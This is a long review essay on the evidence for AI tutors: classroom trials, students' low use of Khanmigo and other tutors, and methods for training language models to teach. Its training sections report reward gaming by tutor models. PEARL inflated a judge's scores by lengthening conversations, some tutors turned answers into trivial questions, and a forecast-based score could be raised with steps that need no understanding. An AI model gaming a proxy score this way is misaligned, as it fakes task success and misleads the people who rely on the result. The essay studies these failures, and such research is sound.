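More practice is at least as good an explanation. When Li and colleagues asked students what they had liked about the tools, 49% of those who gave an informative answer mentioned practice and exam preparation, and one praised the "endless problems." Only 2% mentioned critical thinking, the category that covered getting hints instead of answers. Several instructors had built tools that wrote new practice questions or mock exams. These would probably help students on an exam even if they had little conversation with the tool. At Maryland, though, only about one request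 in nine was about practice or test preparation.

Extra effort by the instructors is harder to rule out. They knew which term their design was running and may have put more into the course that term. Training alone does not explain the difference, because the waiting instructors had the same training and technical support, but they had no new tool to get working that term.

The usage figures make it unlikely that the Maryland tutor directly displaced enough study to explain the losses there. The published results can't separate the effects of instructor design, required attempts, extra practice and extra effort. The gain across 19 universities is stronger evidence about unaided scores than the loss in Maryland, because it was measured on supervised exams and by comparing classes with their own past results.

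### Supervised use and early tests

In most of the trials that found gains, students did not choose whether to use the tutor. The Harvard students used theirs by appointment, the Sierra Leone students in lessons, and the Berlin students in a laboratory. By contrast, Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, a summary of recent evaluations, reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that adding human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. An instructor in Li and colleagues' trial found that students did not use the AI unless they earned bonus points for it or the class required it.

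Teachers can get students to use a tutor more by assigning work on it. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona used for problems their teachers set. The half who did at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised test than similar students who did fewer. The study didn't randomise how much students used Goblins, so the difference may be due to motivation. The standardised test is still useful, because the trials with larger effects mostly used tests built around what they had taught, and older tutoring software also did best on such tests.

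The timing of the tests is a bigger gap in the evidence.

| Trial | Compared with | When students took the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Active-learning class | Shortly after the lesson | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| UK schools | Human tutor alone | On the next topic | 5.5 points |
| Berlin | Textbook only | Same session | 0.23 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | Within days of the last lesson | 0.26 SD |
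| Taipei | Fixed order of problems | End of a five-month course | 0.15 SD |
| 19 universities | Same courses without the new tools | Exams during or after the course | 0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Same software without AI | About a week later | About 3 points |

In Sierra Leone, lessons ended on 5 December 2025 and data collection finished on 10 December, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Final exams are closer to a delayed test, because they cover some material that students learned weeks or months earlier. But students usually revise before an exam, perhaps with the same tutor, so exam scores don't measure how much they would have remembered without revising.

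The Tennessee trial is the clearest delayed test of a tutor's replies. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave some students practice software with an AI tutor and others the same software without it. The tutor avoided giving direct answers and led students through their mistakes. Among students who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the type of question they had practised first. They did no better on the matching question from a topic they had not practised, which suggests the gain came from the practice and not from a general difference between the groups. The gain was only marginally significant, and it came from a single class period. A whole year of such lessons might have a larger effect.

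More tests like this would be useful because early gains can fade. The 0.23 SD gain in Berlin would fall to about 0.12 SD if it halved within one to two weeks, as the gains from the biology tutor Guru did.

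## What do students do when a tutor will not give the answer?

In most of the trials that found gains, someone other than the students decided when they would use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when students decide for themselves. They followed students in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. The tutor, Khanmigo, was set to coach students with hints and questions rather than give answers.

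The students were below grade level in mathematics and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

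Over both years, students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on the district's mathematics test. In the second year, when they practised more, the gain was 0.08 SD, which would move an average student to the 53rd percentile. The 95% confidence interval was almost zero to about 0.16. The district's test also set the level of each student's exercises, which may have favoured Khan Academy. Results from Tennessee's state test, which was not used to set exercises, were still pending in August 2026.

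No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the researchers had to judge the tutor's contribution indirectly. They cite a separate study of Khan Academy without the tutor, which found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. Students in the Tennessee trial practised for about 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would have produced a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The tutor may therefore have added nothing, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small contribution.

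### How often students asked for help

The researchers matched 563 students' messages to Khanmigo in the second year with records of about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Almost every student (96%) tried the tutor at some point, but the median student sent it no messages on two out of three practice days and wrote to it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. When students wrote after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

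| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

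The 14.5% may understate how much students were thinking. Khanmigo tutors with questions, and a student who works out the side of a rectangle and types "6" has answered as required. Oreopoulos and Low note that they can't distinguish this student from one who typed the first number that came to mind.

Students who used Khanmigo more did not clearly learn more. Those who mastered more skills per week scored higher at the end of term, but among students who had mastered equally many, the number of chats made no difference to scores. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it seems, because if chatting helps students master skills, comparing only students who mastered the same number leaves out that benefit.

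### How a stricter tutor can teach less

What a student gains from a tutor depends on how often she uses it and on how much each use teaches. She can also learn from the mistakes she deals with alone, so a simple model needs three quantities:

steps learned = mistakes × [u × t + (1 − u) × a]

- u is the share of mistakes after which she uses the tutor
- t is the chance that she learns the step when she does
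- a is the chance that she learns the step without the tutor

Suppose she makes 100 mistakes in a term and a is 0.04. These values and the others below are invented, except for the strict tutor's 17%, which matches the Tennessee median.

| Invented tutor | Mistakes after which she uses it (u) | Chance of learning from each use (t) | Steps learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: asks questions only | 17% | 0.12 | 5.4 |
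| Direct: explains the mistake | 60% | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| Answer machine: she copies | 60% | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Strict, but she uses it as often as the direct one | 60% | 0.12 | 8.8 |

The student learns 50% more from each use of the strict tutor than from each use of the direct one, but she learns less from it over the term because she uses it less often. She would have to use it after 30% of her mistakes to learn as much as she does from the direct tutor. More frequent use of the answer machine, however, reduces her learning, because she learns more from a mistake when she works on it alone.

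A developer would therefore like students to use a strict tutor more often. The 8.8 in the last row is probably too optimistic, because students who choose to ask for help may be the ones most able to benefit from it. If the other students also used the tutor, the average t would probably fall.

### Putting the help where the mistake is

On 29 January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made the Khanmigo chat open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded, so students no longer had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, either in general or after mistakes.

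The companion experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues was the one-lesson trial with more than 6,000 students, some of whom had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The researchers built the practice software, NUMI, for the experiment. When students with the AI tutor made their first mistake, NUMI guided them through the solution step by step. After later mistakes, it alternated between showing them the solution and guiding them again. Students without the AI tutor saw a written solution after every mistake. Students with the tutor could also sometimes press a button for help getting started on a question, then choose between two possible first steps.

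Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor went through an average of 2.3 of these walkthroughs in the first exercise, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics. These results come from one novel lesson, so they don't show that students would still be as active after a year.

After a mistake, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer to get there. Some of this advantage came from the button for getting started. After a mistake on the first question, the button could account for most of the small gap between the groups. After a mistake on the second, students with the tutor were ahead by 9.4 points, or 5.9 after the researchers' most cautious correction for the button. These comparisons are less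 reliable than a comparison of everyone in each group, because they cover only students who made mistakes and the tutor affected who made them.

In that broader comparison, the gain a week later was only about three percentage points (40.2% correct against 37.0%, p = 0.065). Students with the tutor also got less practice, completing about three fewer questions in the first exercise. In terms of the formula, NUMI raised u, but students had time to make and correct fewer mistakes. Among students who could move on whenever they liked, the tutor made no clear difference to scores on the later test. The researchers expected students to use an explanation better when they have to solve the next problem themselves. These results fit that expectation, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it.

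### Khan Academy's response

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, took a favourable view of the longer trial. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a third figure from it, a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. Students left the remedial sessions once they were doing well enough, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis, which diluted the effect. Khan says the researchers got 0.14 by isolating the students who stayed all year. In fact they divided the second-year gain for everyone by the share of the year that students spent in the sessions:

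0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14

The difference matters because comparing only the students who stayed would bias the result. If Khan Academy helped some students leave, those who stayed would be the ones it had helped least. The division avoids this bias, but it assumes that students gained nothing from earlier practice once they had left. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. Khan is right that most of the comparison schools used other software, which makes this a harder test than a comparison with no practice. But 0.14 is the effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, and is no better evidence for the tutor than 0.06 or 0.08.

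Khan accepts that students seldom used Khanmigo, and says this is why the organisation rebuilt it. Khan Academy tested the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during 2025–26, and planned to give it to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026, according to its report *Built in the Open*. The redesign relaxes the rule against giving answers. Before a student submits an answer, Khanmigo encourages her to try and offers gentle hints. After a wrong answer, it can walk her through the work and explain what went wrong. This is close to the direct tutor in the table, but the student must still make an attempt first.

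*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the new Khanmigo appears automatically after a mistake. Khan also plans to count a problem that a student redoes with Khanmigo's help toward the five correct answers she needs. This would give her a reason to work through her mistake, but a student who learns that assisted answers count may start making mistakes on purpose. The Cognitive Tutors, by contrast, gave no credit for a step completed with a hint.

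Khan Academy has also tried to make each exchange teach more. In tests between October 2025 and April 2026, it measured how often students solved the next problem on the same skill without help. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers improved this by 3.4%, and offering to review earlier skills the student had not mastered improved it by 2.7%. The next problem comes in the same session, so these gains may not last. They are also small compared with the problem of low use. In the invented example, making each use of the strict tutor 3.4% more effective adds about as much learning as raising use from 17% of mistakes to 18%.

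### Low use of other tutors

The Tennessee students had supervised sessions for using Khanmigo. Among all students with access to Khanmigo, about 15% engage with it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.

Reading tutors have the same difficulty. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes a Stanford study in which young children in two districts were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI literacy tutor. Working independently, they averaged about two minutes a week in an after-school programme and five in class. Researchers randomly assigned some children a helper to motivate them and deal with technical problems, which raised their averages to about three and almost ten minutes. Many children never logged on. Those who did spent 13 to 26 minutes in a session, so the averages were low mainly because children seldom started. The researchers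 don't know why, but teachers may have given the children something else to do.

*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that in a Utah evaluation of the reading tutor Amira, 249 of 8,036 at-risk children (about 3%) used it for the recommended time. This is in line with what researchers call the "five-percent problem", in which only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

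The result depends on what counts as enough use. Half of the Arizona students with the mathematics tutor Goblins solved at least two problems a week, but Barshay notes that only 6% of them used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

### Why students don't ask

One explanation is that students avoid effort. Oreopoulos and Low favour a version of this, in which asking for help takes effort now but benefits the student only later. They add that many students avoid help out of habit. Students who used the older tutors often avoided help too, even after several errors on the same step. In an interview reported in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Khan compared Khanmigo to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which he said some would do but most wouldn't.

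But students who didn't message the tutor may have corrected the mistake themselves or asked the adult in the room, who had only a handful of students to look after. The 17% includes only messages to Khanmigo, so the share of mistakes that students ignored was probably well below 83%.

Another explanation is that students want answers and leave when they don't get them. Barshay writes that the Tennessee students largely stopped using Khanmigo after it refused. Some were annoyed, including one who asked for the answer because she had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again. But only 12.6% of messages were classed as low-effort, and requests for the answer were only some of those. Students still in the remedial sessions also kept up about 2.6 chats a week throughout the second year, a rate that would probably have fallen if refusals were steadily driving them away.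 The most easily discouraged students may have given up before then.

Other evidence counts against refusal as the main cause of low use. Children hardly used the reading tutors, even though reading aloud involves no answer for a tutor to withhold. In the Turkish experiment, students used the version of GPT-4 that withheld solutions more than the one that gave them, though the marks they could gain by persisting may partly explain this.

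A third possibility is that typing into a chat is a poor way to get help. To ask a useful question about 3(x − 4), a student has to know that she went wrong at the bracket and then put this into words. In Tennessee, students clicked on ready-made prompts more often than they wrote a question or a step of reasoning. Khan gives this as a reason for Khanmigo's redesign in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. The redesigned Khanmigo asks students to explain how they got an answer instead of waiting for a question. Jing Liu, who studied Goblins, suspects that its students liked talking aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher, but nobody has tested that feature separately.

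In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Dan Meyer, a critic of AI tutors, draws a harsher conclusion from the same history. He asks why Khanmigo had to become steadily more insistent if its help was so valuable. This is a fair challenge to the early predictions of a revolution. But students also click past useful hints and put off useful homework, so their reluctance is not good evidence that the help is worthless.

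In supervised lessons, getting students to start using the tutor seems to be a bigger problem than the tutor withholding answers. The self-opening chat failed, which suggests that making the chat visible is not enough, while NUMI's results suggest that students will accept help that begins with their own mistake. But NUMI also gave many of its students a rule that made the help worth having, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which feature mattered.

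### Study modes and the option to leave

A tutor's refusal to give the answer probably matters more when students work at home, where they can easily find a chatbot that will. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added learning modes to their general chatbots: study mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini and learning mode in Claude. These modes guide students with questions and smaller steps instead of going straight to a solution. At launch, students could turn them on and off themselves. The classrooms in Sierra Leone also used Guided Learning, but as part of the lesson.

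Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, write that students often bypass ChatGPT's study mode by switching back to the ordinary one. They cite earlier research for this and give no rate. Their interviews with 16 computer science students suggest why it happens. Six of the 16 said that, for at least one kind of work, they would switch to another chatbot or stop using theirs if it refused to write the essay, answer or code they wanted. The group was very small, the students were predicting their own behavior, and most of them were using chatbots to finish coursework.

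The same students did not always want answers. Of the five who used chatbots to solve course quizzes, four admitted copying when a deadline was close, but all five preferred to understand the solution when they had time, partly because they would later sit exams without a chatbot. One said he would study a quiz properly if it was linked to an exam, but otherwise just copied. A study mode that he chose to use before an exam might suit him well, but he would probably turn it off the night before a deadline.

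A company can make a study mode harder to avoid by making it the default. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically places users it estimates to be 13 to 17 in this version, which it says is designed to help them learn and think critically. A default reaches students who would never have chosen a study mode, but it can't stop a student from pasting the same equation into another company's chatbot. If she does, the first company will see only that she asked for less help.

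## How can a language model be trained to teach instead of answer?

Most of the tutors described so far are general chatbots whose developers instructed them to hold back. A developer can also train the model itself towards a different goal. Ordinary preference training and teaching try to maximise different things:

- preference training: the score a rater gives the reply
- teaching: the student's score on a later test, taken without help

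*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why language models tend to answer rather than teach. In much of the text they first learn from, an answer directly follows a question. Preference training then rewards immediate helpfulness.

General preference scores seem to be a poor measure of good teaching. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, on 482 replies by novice tutors, each paired with an expert's improved version. General-purpose reward models scored the expert's version higher only slightly more often than chance. A small one trained on examples of better and worse tutoring did so 84% of the time. So a model can learn the difference, but apparently not from ordinary preference data. Nobody measured whether students learned more from the experts' versions, though.

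Training a model directly on students' later success is difficult, partly because test results are noisy. Suppose one style of hint raises the share of students who solve a test problem a week later from 60% to 65%. An experiment would need roughly 1,500 students per style to detect that difference reliably, and training compares a very large number of possible replies. The test also comes a week after the conversation and gives only one mark for all of it. If the tutor sent ten messages, the mark doesn't show whether the third helped, the seventh confused the student, or a teacher explained the topic again before the test.

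Developers therefore train on a substitute that a computer can calculate at once, often using a language model to simulate the student. Adak and colleagues describe a choice between scoring individual messages, which is easy for the model to learn from but also easy to exploit, and scoring outcomes at the end of a conversation, which is closer to measuring what a student learns but is noisier and depends on the simulated student.

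### Prompting and imitation

The simplest method is to write better instructions without changing the model. Macina, Daheim and colleagues' reward model scored GPT-4o's replies above a human teacher's 50% of the time when the instructions were only to act as an experienced and caring teacher. When the instructions listed specific behaviours, such as asking guiding questions, the figure rose to 82%. Most other models improved much less.

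Instructions don't reliably prevent answer leakage, in which a tutor reveals the solution before the student has worked it out. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several newer models the same instruction to teach by questioning and had another model score how well each avoided leakage. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80 out of 100, and GPT-5.1 scored 52.

A developer can instead fine-tune a model (train it further) to imitate tutoring dialogues, but the model then also learns the tutors' weaknesses. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on human tutors' messages, many of which were just requests to try again. GPT-4o's average rating of the model's teaching quality fell from 7.2 out of 10 to 4.7.

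Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at mathematics. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on simulated tutoring conversations that had passed a quality check. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on school word problems and from 75.4% to 66.0% on a harder set. A likely reason is that good tutoring dialogues contain few complete solutions, so the model gets less practice at producing them. The loss matters for teaching because a tutor must be able to solve a problem to tell whether a student has solved it. On MathTutorBench's test of telling right student solutions from wrong ones, the tutor SocraticLM scored 0.05 out of 1, while the mathematics model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.43.

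### LearnLM

Google's LearnLM kept preference training but changed what people judged. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes the method as using human preferences to improve how well the model follows teaching instructions over several turns of conversation. Whoever sets up the tutor provides the instructions. In principle, one teacher could ask for hints only and another for a worked example first, so Google did not have to settle on a single definition of good teaching.

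The training data mixed synthetic examples with examples by teachers, and Macina, Daheim and colleagues report that the teachers' examples got extra weight. Collecting human preferences on this scale is expensive, so most academic groups look for an automatic score. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models.

People still rated the replies rather than measuring what students later remembered. In the UK classroom trial, human tutors made 44.3% of their edits to LearnLM's messages to keep its pace from exasperating students, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. A rater reading a transcript can easily approve of one more probing question because the rater doesn't have to answer it.

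### Predicting the next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues added a forecast of what the student would do next. At each point in a tutoring conversation, they collected possible messages from a human tutor and three language models. A student model, similar in purpose to knowledge tracing, estimated the probability *y* that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o rated each message against teaching principles, such as identifying the error and withholding the final answer, which gave a score *r* between 0 and 1. They combined the two:

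score = λy + (1 − λ)r

The weight λ was normally 0.5. Whenever two messages' scores differed by more than 0.1, the pair was used to train a small open model to favour the higher-scoring message.

In one test conversation, a student is calculating the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half-dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told her to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both messages got full marks for teaching, but the student model's predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's message and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. The messages' overall scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92, so this pair would have trained a model to prefer the easier question.

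Over the whole test set, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% with the trained tutor, 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with human tutors. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues found that the tutor achieved this mainly by setting concrete, manageable tasks. A smaller step is often what a stuck student needs, but nearly anyone can halve 50, so a correct answer is little evidence that she could find the profit alone. A tutor could keep raising this score by cutting problems into steps that require no understanding, and only the teaching score would discourage that.

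*Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan, 2025) found that a tutor's strategy was highly indicative of how the student did, which gives such forecasts some basis. A forecast for a single message is hard to verify, though. When two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, their rankings barely correlated with each other (0.06) or with the student model's (0.08). The training conversations also used GPT-3.5 in place of real students.

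### Putting a price on leakage

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They scored whole conversations instead of single messages. Their simulated student was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that could solve each chosen problem in 1% to 60% of attempts. It had eight separate conversations with the tutor about each problem. After each one, it tried the problem again several times. Training made the tutor's messages more likely if their conversation scored above the average of the eight, and less likely otherwise. Every message in a conversation got equal credit, so the method relies on useful messages appearing more often in successful conversations.

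The score, or reward, for a conversation was:

reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judges were prompts to another language model, which checked whether the tutor had leaked the answer or had been unhelpful in some other way. λ is the penalty for a rejection. Suppose the student solves 90% of attempts after the tutor states the answer and 60% after hints. If λ is 0, stating the answer gets an average reward of 0.90 and hints get 0.60. Raising λ to 0.75 cuts the reward for stating the answer to 0.15, so hints get the higher reward. In general, leaking the answer gets a higher reward only if it raises the solve rate by more than λ.

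They trained a separate tutor at each price and tested it on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
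| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 points and the solve rate by only 5, so most of the leaks had done little to raise the solve rate. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points but lowered the solve rate by nearly 10, about six times as much per leak avoided. The results in between don't fall on a smooth curve, which suggests that training runs vary a good deal and that small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

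With the penalty λ at 1 or more, a rejected conversation can never score higher than an accepted one, but the tutors still leaked some answers. The training judge may have missed some of these leaks, since a different model did the final check. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also saw tutors trained with low penalties turn the answer into a trivial question, such as "2+3=?".

The paper reports that reinforcement learning preserved the model's mathematics better than fine-tuning, with a loss of only 0.7 points on school word problems for a version with a stricter form of the penalty. Word-problem accuracy fell further for two other versions in the paper's MathTutorBench results, from 87% to 79% for the λ = 0.75 tutor and to 83% for the λ = 1.25 tutor.

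The test itself is a larger weakness. The simulated student could still see the whole conversation when it retried the same problem, so if the tutor had leaked the answer, the student only had to copy it. The 36-point gain at λ = 0 is therefore poor evidence of teaching, and the penalty had to counteract a reward that favoured leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would be delayed and use new problems.

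### Testing the student on a new problem

Macina, Manu Kapur (who developed productive failure) and Sachan changed how the student is tested. Their method, EDUARDO, also trains a tutor with Llama 3.1 8B as the student, but after the tutoring the student gets a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. Before the student tries it, the program replaces every message from the tutor with a placeholder, so only the student's own messages remain.

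Suppose the tutor helped with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and the new problem is 4(x − 2) = 3x + 7. If the tutor wrote out the solution and the student replied "ok thanks", the student has nothing useful to look back on. If the student wrote "the 3 multiplies both terms, so it's 3x − 12", it can use that line again. The reward depends on the improvement over the student's success rate before the conversation:

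gain = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A student who goes from 25% to 55% has improved by 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, a gain of 0.40. A tutor therefore gets as much credit for closing 40% of the gap on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Although giving answers no longer helps on this test, a tutor trained on the gain alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. It achieved the same gain as one that withheld the solution, so training did not discourage telling. Macina, Kapur and Sachan therefore gave a conversation a fixed penalty, whatever the student's gain, if the tutor states something false or hands over the solution. Because the gain no longer favours telling, they could use the same settings for models of every size, without searching for the right λ.

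EDUARDO trained open models of four sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Training raised the share of replies that MathTutorBench's reward model scored above a human teacher's from 30% to 78% for the smallest tutor and from 82% to 89% for the largest. The largest tutor also matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on MathTutorBench and Claude Opus 4.8 on TutorMoments, another tutoring benchmark, with much less hidden reasoning before each reply. These results make EDUARDO the most convincing automatic training method so far, although it has yet to show that people learn more from the tutors it trains.

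The reward did not target particular teaching moves, but training changed which ones the tutor used. The tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify a step, but it stopped gradually withdrawing help, for example by setting independent work. Withdrawing help prepares students to solve later problems without the tutor, and each training conversation covered only one problem. Training that ends after one problem will therefore tend not to teach a tutor to withdraw help.

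### Do simulated students react like real ones?

Training a tutor with a simulated student that learns too easily would reward explanations that leave real students confused. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested simulated students on about 1,900 real conversations between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi. Each model read the start of a conversation and wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student actually wrote.

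Models prompted to act as students gave too many correct answers, asked for information too often and went off the subject too rarely. One prompted version of GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 words a message, compared with 4.1 for real students. When the real student had made an error, prompted GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2 to 3% of the time, and small models fine-tuned on real conversations made it 5 to 8% of the time. Even when given a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 made the same error only 19% of the time.

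The error figures are less serious than they look, because nobody could often predict a particular child's next mistake, and a tutor in training needs only a realistic range of mistakes. The excess of correct, polite and talkative replies is more damaging. The real students in the Tennessee trial usually sent Khanmigo nothing after a mistake, and a tutor that has practised only on cooperative students has had little chance to learn how to teach uncooperative ones.

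EDUARDO uses a weak model as the student, so the tutor has to find and correct the model's real errors instead of errors it was told to act out. But these errors may not resemble a 13-year-old's, and the model can process a long explanation that might bore a teenager.

Another approach is to train the simulation on records of real learners. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many learners' records, then adjusted a copy to each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the simulations chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the same role. After a tutor's guidance, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

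The 51% is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, but the 91% isn't, because Yang and colleagues scored each simulation on whether it reached the correct response after guidance, not on whether the real player did. A simulation that accepted every correction would score 100%, even though it would learn too easily. Still, expert players rated a chess tutor trained with these simulations as more accurate and more personalised than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's chess improved.

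Checking a simulation properly means comparing how real and simulated students change after different kinds of help. Adak and colleagues call this interventional fidelity and treat plausible-sounding messages as the weakest form of evidence. In Chang and colleagues' study, experts could tell simulated replies from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a simulated student that sounds real can still learn from a hint that would confuse a real student.

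### Judges that reward the style of teaching

Judge models cause a different problem, because a tutor can learn to produce whatever they reward as teaching. Chang and colleagues trained a tutor, PEARL, on eight scores from a judge model, including accuracy, guidance by questioning and emotional support. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After they refined the scoring and penalised extra rounds, conversations shrank to 6.9 rounds and the average score rose to 92.9, so most of the extra questions had evidently added nothing that even this judge rewarded.

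Experienced teachers then compared complete conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred PEARL to its untrained version 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. PEARL had scored far higher than GPT-5.1 for not leaking answers (76.5 against 51.6), so these teachers don't seem to have treated withholding answers as the most important part of teaching.

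Chang and colleagues also tested how often reward models matched teachers' choices in 300 pairs of conversations. Their own model matched 82% of the time, but the MathTutorBench model matched only 50.7%, about chance. This weakens EDUARDO's results, because its win rates over human teachers come from the MathTutorBench model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that model was built to score single replies and Chang and colleagues were testing it against their own. But it shows that a score can separate expert from novice replies in one dataset and still do no better than chance at choosing between whole conversations.

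### When telling would teach more

A tutor can also leak too little. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked almost nothing, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points, less than with an untrained small model. They suggest that LearnLM's training penalised leakage too heavily for students who need direct guidance. When they trained their own tutor only on the judges' approval, without rewarding the solve rate, the gain was also small, at 7.6 points.

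A tutor that produces low gains for a simulated student may still help people learn. In the UK trial, students did at least as well with a supervised version of LearnLM as with human tutors.

EDUARDO's rule against handing over solutions comes from research on human learners rather than from its training results, since telling and not telling produced equal gains in its simulations. That research also includes students for whom a worked solution is the better choice, such as beginners learning a procedure. A tutor that always follows the rule can't find out when a solution would be better. To learn when to tell, it would need a simulated student that, like people, learns more from being told in some situations and less in others. Nobody has yet shown that such a simulation exists.

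### Scoring tutors without students

Most comparisons of tutors use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. MathTutorBench has seven, covering mathematical skill, understanding of students' mistakes and the quality of the next reply. Its original results, for models from 2024, include these:

| Model | Word problems solved | Right answer reached after a student's mistake | Replies preferred to a human teacher's |
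|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 19% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 13% | 64% |

A language model can be good at solving problems but bad at teaching. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized for mathematics, solved nearly nine problems in ten, but the reward model almost never scored its replies above a teacher's. Macina, Daheim and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two skills, although LearnLM did well on both.

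The reply score in the last row is somewhat suspect. Llama 3.2 3B solved the fewest problems in the table and rarely recovered from a student's mistake, yet its replies scored as well as LearnLM's. A model can generate "Can you check your second step?" even when it can't determine whether that step is wrong. The reply contains a guiding question either way, so a high score from the reward model means little unless the tutor also does well on the other tasks.

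Newer models haven't closed the gap entirely. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on mathematics tutoring up to eighth grade. The models excelled at tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply principles such as setting a suitable challenge. Models fine-tuned on the researchers' teaching data improved substantially, which is encouraging, but the improvement was measured on the researchers' own benchmark, so it wasn't an independent test.

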